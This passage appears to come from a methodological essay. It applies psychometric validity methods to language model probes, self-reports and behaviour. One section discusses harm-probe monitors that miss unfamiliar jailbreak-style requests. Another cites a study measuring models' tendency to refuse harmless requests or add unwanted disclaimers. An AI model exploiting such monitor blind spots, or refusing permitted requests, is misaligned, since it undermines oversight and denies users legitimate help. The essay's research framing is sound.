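The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold ones are correlations between measurements of the same trait by two methods. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The bold figures should be clearly above zero. They should exceed the correlations between different traits, both when the methods differ (0.14 and 0.06) and when the method is the same (0.74 and 0.27). The traits should also relate to each other in the same way whichever methods the researcher uses.

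These data fail badly, because classmates' ratings of courtesy predict their ratings of honesty far better than they predict courtesy on the word test. The word test's low reliability explains only part of this, since correcting for it raises the correlation between the two measures of courtesy from 0.13 to only 0.25.

Campbell and Fiske complained that most published studies contained only a fragment of a multitrait-multimethod matrix, often a single correlation between two methods. A paper that reports one correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias has the same weakness. In language model research, "method" covers both the readout and the input set, so even a full matrix could show that the method matters without showing which of the two is responsible.

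### Two attitude tests with the same pictures

*Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?* (Payne, Burkley and Stokes, 2008) separated the two explanations. In the implicit test, students saw a Black or White face for a tenth of a second, then a Chinese character, and rated how pleasant the character was. People tend to rate the character higher after a face they like, even when researchers warn them not to. The explicit test used the same faces, characters and four-point scale, but students rated the face. They also filled in two ordinary questionnaires about racial attitudes.

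Among 75 students, the implicit test correlated with the questionnaires at only 0.25 and 0.24. The explicit face ratings correlated with the questionnaires at 0.25 and 0.26, but they should have matched them much better if the implicit test's low correlations were due to a difference between implicit and explicit attitudes. The implicit and explicit face ratings, which used the same pictures and scale, correlated with each other at 0.64. Given their reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.71, the highest expected correlation was about 0.70.

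A second experiment, with 48 students, used both tests with faces and also with group labels such as "Black Americans". Its published correlations include every combination of test and material:

| Comparison across students | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Different tests, different material | 0.39 and 0.39 |
| Different tests, same material | 0.48 (faces) and 0.65 (labels) |
| Same test, different material | 0.50 (implicit) and 0.39 (explicit) |

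Using the same material raised the average correlation from 0.39 to about 0.57, while using the same test raised it only to about 0.45. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions from any single difference. For example, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.48 runs from 0.23 to 0.68. But when Payne and colleagues ranked ten pairs of implicit and explicit measures by how similar the tests were, the ranking correlated at 0.90 with how strongly the measures agreed.

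Matched tests might agree only because they share a procedure. To check this, the researchers used the same two tests to measure attitudes to race and to beer. The two tests correlated at 0.44 for race and 0.41 for beer, but correlations between the two topics ranged from −0.20 to 0.03. The shared procedure alone therefore did not create the agreement.

Matching the two tests didn't make them interchangeable either. Payne and colleagues report a fourth experiment in which some students were under pressure to avoid showing prejudice, and results on the matched tests still diverged as theory predicted. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test* reached a similar conclusion with 287 people and up to seven attitude topics. Its statistical models, which separated out the influence of the method, fitted the data better with distinct implicit and explicit attitudes than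 with a single attitude, although the two were sometimes strongly related. In psychology, then, mismatched tests accounted for much of the disagreement but not all of it.

### Twenty-five models describe themselves

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, applied these ideas to language models. Earlier studies had given models human personality questionnaires, and one of them, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), found that most models' self-reported traits matched their behaviour no better than chance. Human traits may not suit models, so Contreras wrote statements about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model rated its agreement with every statement 30 times, and the answers formed five stable traits.

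For behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday requests. A panel of three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Model judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
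| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The self-reports do not meet Campbell and Fiske's third requirement. Self-reported deference and self-reported guardedness correlate at −0.64, much more strongly than either correlates with the same trait measured in behaviour. Contreras concludes that models' self-reports are largely unrelated to their behaviour.

The self-reports and the behaviour came from different prompts, the former from survey statements with a five-point scale and the latter from open-ended chat. The human raters and the model judges assessed replies to the same 20 requests. Agreement was 0.51 between the measures that shared inputs and 0.09 between those that used different inputs.

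The study also includes a direct check on how much the inputs matter. Besides rating the statements, the models answered scenario questions by choosing the reply they would be most likely to give. Both formats are self-report and covered the same tendencies. Across models, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.07 on average, so the two formats agreed with each other no better than self-report agreed with behaviour. Repeating the statements would not have revealed this disagreement, because scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. Contreras acknowledges that the gap between self-report and behaviour may reflect inconsistency between formats. The study is good evidence that survey answers don't predict chat behaviour, but it can't show whether a model would misdescribe its own reply to a request it was shown.

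*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) made the inputs more similar by turning questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios, and still found stark inconsistencies across 25 models. However, a model's self-report can be accurate despite such a mismatch. For example, a model may correctly report that it usually recommends considering the other person's view, then advise against it in a scenario where that view is harmful.

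Self-report and behaviour can also agree strongly. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, had models play 75 well-known characters and public figures. Across these personas, self-reported traits correlated with choices in scenarios at 0.80 on average, and with open-ended answers at 0.71. The correlations could be high partly because the personas differ from each other far more than ordinary chat models do, or because every test of a persona had the same description of it in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also applied Campbell and Fiske's requirements. In 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset, measurements of the same trait by different methods agreed more than measurements of different traits did. They say they can't rule out a response style common to all of a model's answers.

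### Four scores instead of two

Before choosing texts, a researcher has to decide what the property is and which labels define it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78% gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The researcher also has to use the same labels for both readouts, because different labels can produce a gap by themselves.

The next step is a crossed design with at least two readouts and two input sets. In the earlier invented example, a probe and a model's answers both had to tell true statements from false ones, some of them plain and some under pressure from an insistent user. Suppose a published study tested the probe only on plain items and the answers only on pressured ones. It reports scores of 95 and 68, a gap of 27 points. At least three situations fit those two figures:

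| Probe, plain | Probe, pressured | Answers, plain | Answers, pressured | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 70 | 93 | 68 | Different inputs |
| 95 | 94 | 69 | 68 | A real divergence on both kinds of item |
| 95 | 94 | 93 | 68 | A real divergence, but only under pressure |

Only the two middle columns distinguish the rows, and the published study omitted both. The columns also show how each readout changes when the items change. In the first row, both readouts drop by 25 points. In the second, neither changes by more than a point, so the choice of items can't explain the gap.

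The same design works for rankings of models. If two readouts give more similar rankings on the same input set than either one gives across different sets, the inputs are the more likely cause of the disagreement. In the reverse case, the readouts are. A study needs at least two input sets, and preferably more, because a result that holds for two may still depend on something they have in common.

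### Checking the probe

A probe's failure to transfer can hide a real divergence as well as create a false one, so the first row of the table is ambiguous. The probe's score of 70 on pressured items might mean that truth is harder to extract under pressure, or that a probe trained on plain items uses the wrong direction for pressured ones. To find out, the researcher has to train a second probe on pressured items. If it also scores about 70, the first row's interpretation holds. If it scores 94, the activations do separate true from false but the model's answers don't reflect it, and the result belongs in the third row.

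A study that uses two sets of inputs should report results for all four combinations of training and test data. It should also keep all items from the same template, author or website on the same side of the split between training and test data. A random split can put them on both sides, and the probe can then score well by recognising the source. Each source also needs examples of both labels. If all the harmful requests come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, a probe can learn the difference between the datasets however the items are split.

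Researchers should run a text-only baseline on both input sets, using the same labels and split as the probe, because the wording may reveal the label in one set but not the other.

Even a label that no wording predicts can be within reach of a probe flexible enough to memorise. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity:

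$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

For statements about cities, a control task could assign "true" or "false" to each city at random. Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, while a simpler probe scores 93% and 60%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity (the real score minus the control score) is 33 points instead of 5, so its score on the real task is much better evidence about the model.

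A control task is a stricter check than shuffling the labels sentence by sentence. After an ordinary shuffle, memorised labels are useless for new sentences, so even a probe that relies on memory drops to chance and appears to pass. In a control task, the same words recur in the test sentences, so memorising their labels raises the probe's score.

### Making the comparison fair

Differences in cut-offs can also look like differences in what a model represents. If the study compares accuracy, it should set both readouts' cut-offs using the same labelled examples. If it compares alarms, it should set the cut-offs so that both readouts raise false alarms equally often on harmless texts of the kind under test. Ordinary harmless prompts aren't a safe substitute, because Mishra and colleagues found that cut-offs set on them produced many more false alarms on reworded harmless prompts.

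If the input explanation is right, the gap should close on matched inputs, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove that it has closed. Suppose a probe and a model's answers are tested on the same 500 items. Only the probe is right on 30 items and only the answers are right on 25, so the probe leads by 1 percentage point, which is far from significant. But the 90% interval runs from −1.4 to 3.4 points, so a researcher who considers a 3-point gap meaningful can't rule one out.

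An equivalence test deals with this by requiring the whole interval to lie within a margin that the researcher chose beforehand. A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With 2,000 items and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.2 points, and the readouts would count as equivalent. Few studies could currently report such a result, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

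For correlations, what counts is the number of models, however many items each one answers. The number needed to detect a true correlation $r$ with 80% power at the usual 5% level is approximately

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

For $r = 0.5$ this gives about 29 models. With eight models, as in the surname study, a study is likely to detect only correlations of about 0.85 or more. With 25 models, it is likely to detect correlations of about 0.53 or more. Showing that matching the inputs makes a difference takes more models. A study would need about 39 to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 on the same inputs from one of 0.2 on different inputs, if the two correlations were independent. Models from one developer often share training data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

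Model size can produce a correlation by itself. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, showed that when researchers use standard statistical models to extract general capabilities from benchmark scores, the result is often little more than a stand-in for size. If a probe score and a behavioural score each correlate with size at 0.8, they will correlate with each other at 0.64 even if they have nothing else in common. A study of small and large models should therefore also report the correlation with size held constant:

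$$r_{ab \cdot s} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{as}\,r_{bs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{as}^2)(1-r_{bs}^2)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two scores and $s$ is size, usually on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, so the correlation disappears.

A researcher who can test only a few models will learn more from item-by-item comparisons within each model, because these depend on the number of items, which is much easier to increase than the number of models.

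### Changing the representation

If a gap remains on matched inputs, with a well-trained probe and a fair comparison, the activations contain information that the answers don't reflect. The model may still use that information in other ways. To find out, the researcher has to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

In the hiring example, the auditor could delete the gender direction from the activations while the model reads job applications. If the shortlist changes, the model was using that direction. If it stays the same, the model may not use gender when it shortlists, which would be a real divergence. But the model may also have a second copy of the information elsewhere, so the auditor should train a new probe after the deletion and check that it fails. Or the direction may come from biographies and have little to do with how the model represents gender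 in applications. The auditor can avoid this problem by finding the direction on applications instead.

Deleting any direction can damage a model, so the auditor also needs to delete random directions of similar size and compare the effects. If both kinds of deletion change the shortlist equally, the auditor can't infer anything about gender from the change.

A study can also intervene on the behaviour and check whether the representation changes too. Payne and colleagues' fourth experiment followed this logic, since social pressure should affect what people say about a face more than their immediate reaction to it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues similarly used fine-tuning to weaken refusal, then measured harm on the same requests. If one readout changes and the other doesn't while the texts and labels stay the same, a difference in inputs can't be the reason.

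### The same sentences and a remaining difference

Matched test sentences can settle only part of the question, as a July 2026 comparison shows. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* tested 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, on 67 sets of sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". It measured the share of pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and the share in which a probe gave it a higher score. Neither measure needs a cut-off, and both use the same pairs.

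The probe's result ranged from 13.4 points below the probability measure to 6.9 points above it. The probe was mostly behind in small models and caught up as size increased, with a correlation of 0.79 between its advantage and the logarithm of model size. Some kinds of grammatical error favoured the probe in nearly all the models, and others favoured probability in nearly all of them. Random noise would not produce such a consistent pattern, and different test sentences can't explain it because both measures used the same ones.

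To guard against misleading probes, the paper also compared each probe with others trained on shuffled labels. It then trained probes on grammatical sentences to which the model assigned low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it assigned high probability. If the probes had detected only probability, their accuracy should have fallen sharply, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points.

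However, the two measurements shared only their test sentences. For this comparison, the probe was trained on a different benchmark, a collection of examples from linguistics papers and a textbook. Its poor results in small models may therefore be a transfer failure, and it may have done well on the kinds of error that its training examples covered best. Where it did better than probability, its training labels may have helped. The probe also used only the last layer's activations at the final punctuation mark, while the probability of a sentence depends on every word.

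The remaining gap is a real difference between two readouts on the same sentences. The paper goes further and suggests that models may encode grammatical information that their output probabilities don't reflect. To test that, the researchers would have to train a probe on part of each test set, give the probability measure the same labels, and see how much of the difference remains.

### When a transfer failure is the result that matters

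People who build monitors may object to retraining probes at all. A monitor has to work on inputs that nobody has labelled, such as a new jailbreak or a kind of lie that no researcher has thought of. If its probe fails on them, the monitor fails, even if a retrained probe would have worked. On this view, a transfer failure is a real defect, and correcting for it explains away the most important result.

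For judging a monitor, the relevant figure is the original probe's score, with its original cut-off, on texts from sources not used in training. Matching the inputs would make the monitor look better than it is. Wang and colleagues' harm probes missed most of the requests in two unfamiliar collections, and an operator who relied on them would have let those requests through.

But whether a probe is useful and what a model represents are separate questions. When prompted directly, the models in that study classified nearly all the same requests as unsafe, so the probes' failure is poor evidence about what the models represent. The remedy also depends on why the probe failed. Better training data may fix the monitor if the probe learned the wrong features, but no probe on those activations will work if they don't distinguish the new requests from harmless ones.

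The objection is partly right even for questions about representation, because a truth probe may fail on a new subject when the model represents truth differently there. That difference would be a finding about the model, but it wouldn't show that the model's answers diverge from what it represents.

### Which steps the main studies took

Most of the main studies took some of these precautions, but the precautions differ, and so does the step that would do most to settle what each result means:

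| Study | Same texts for both readouts? | Steps it took | Most useful missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (bias) | No, apart from some shared words | Altered the embeddings and measured both kinds of bias again | One set of texts for both measures |
| Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (bias) | Partly | Aligned the notion of bias, the groups and the source of sentences one at a time | More models |
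| Orgad and Belinkov (bias) | Yes on biographies, no on Winobias | Measured the probe on a second set | Task scores on the second set |
| Abdullah X (bias) | No | Tested for equivalence with a margin set beforehand | Both questions about the same profiles |
| Haller and colleagues (truth) | Yes | Altered the statements in several ways and trained a new probe each time | A new choice of layer for altered statements |
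| Ying and colleagues (truth) | Mainly compared probes with probes | Tested each probe on every dataset and steered the model | A text-only baseline |
| Gekhman and colleagues (truth) | Yes | Compared answers within one question, so cut-offs played no part | A text-only baseline, and labels for the output measures |
| Villuri and colleagues (truth) | Yes | Fitted a cut-off to the output score and tested surface features | An output classifier with all the probe's labels |
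| Mishra and colleagues (refusal) | Yes | Used text-only baselines, equal false alarms and 15 models | Reliable labels for refusal |
| Cao, Lyu and colleagues (refusal) | Yes | Kept the probe and requests fixed while fine-tuning changed the model | Reworded requests |
| Contreras (self-report) | No | Compared two formats of self-report | The same prompts for self-report and behaviour |
| *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* | Yes, for testing | Used shuffled labels and separated grammar from probability | For the comparison, a probe trained on the test benchmark |
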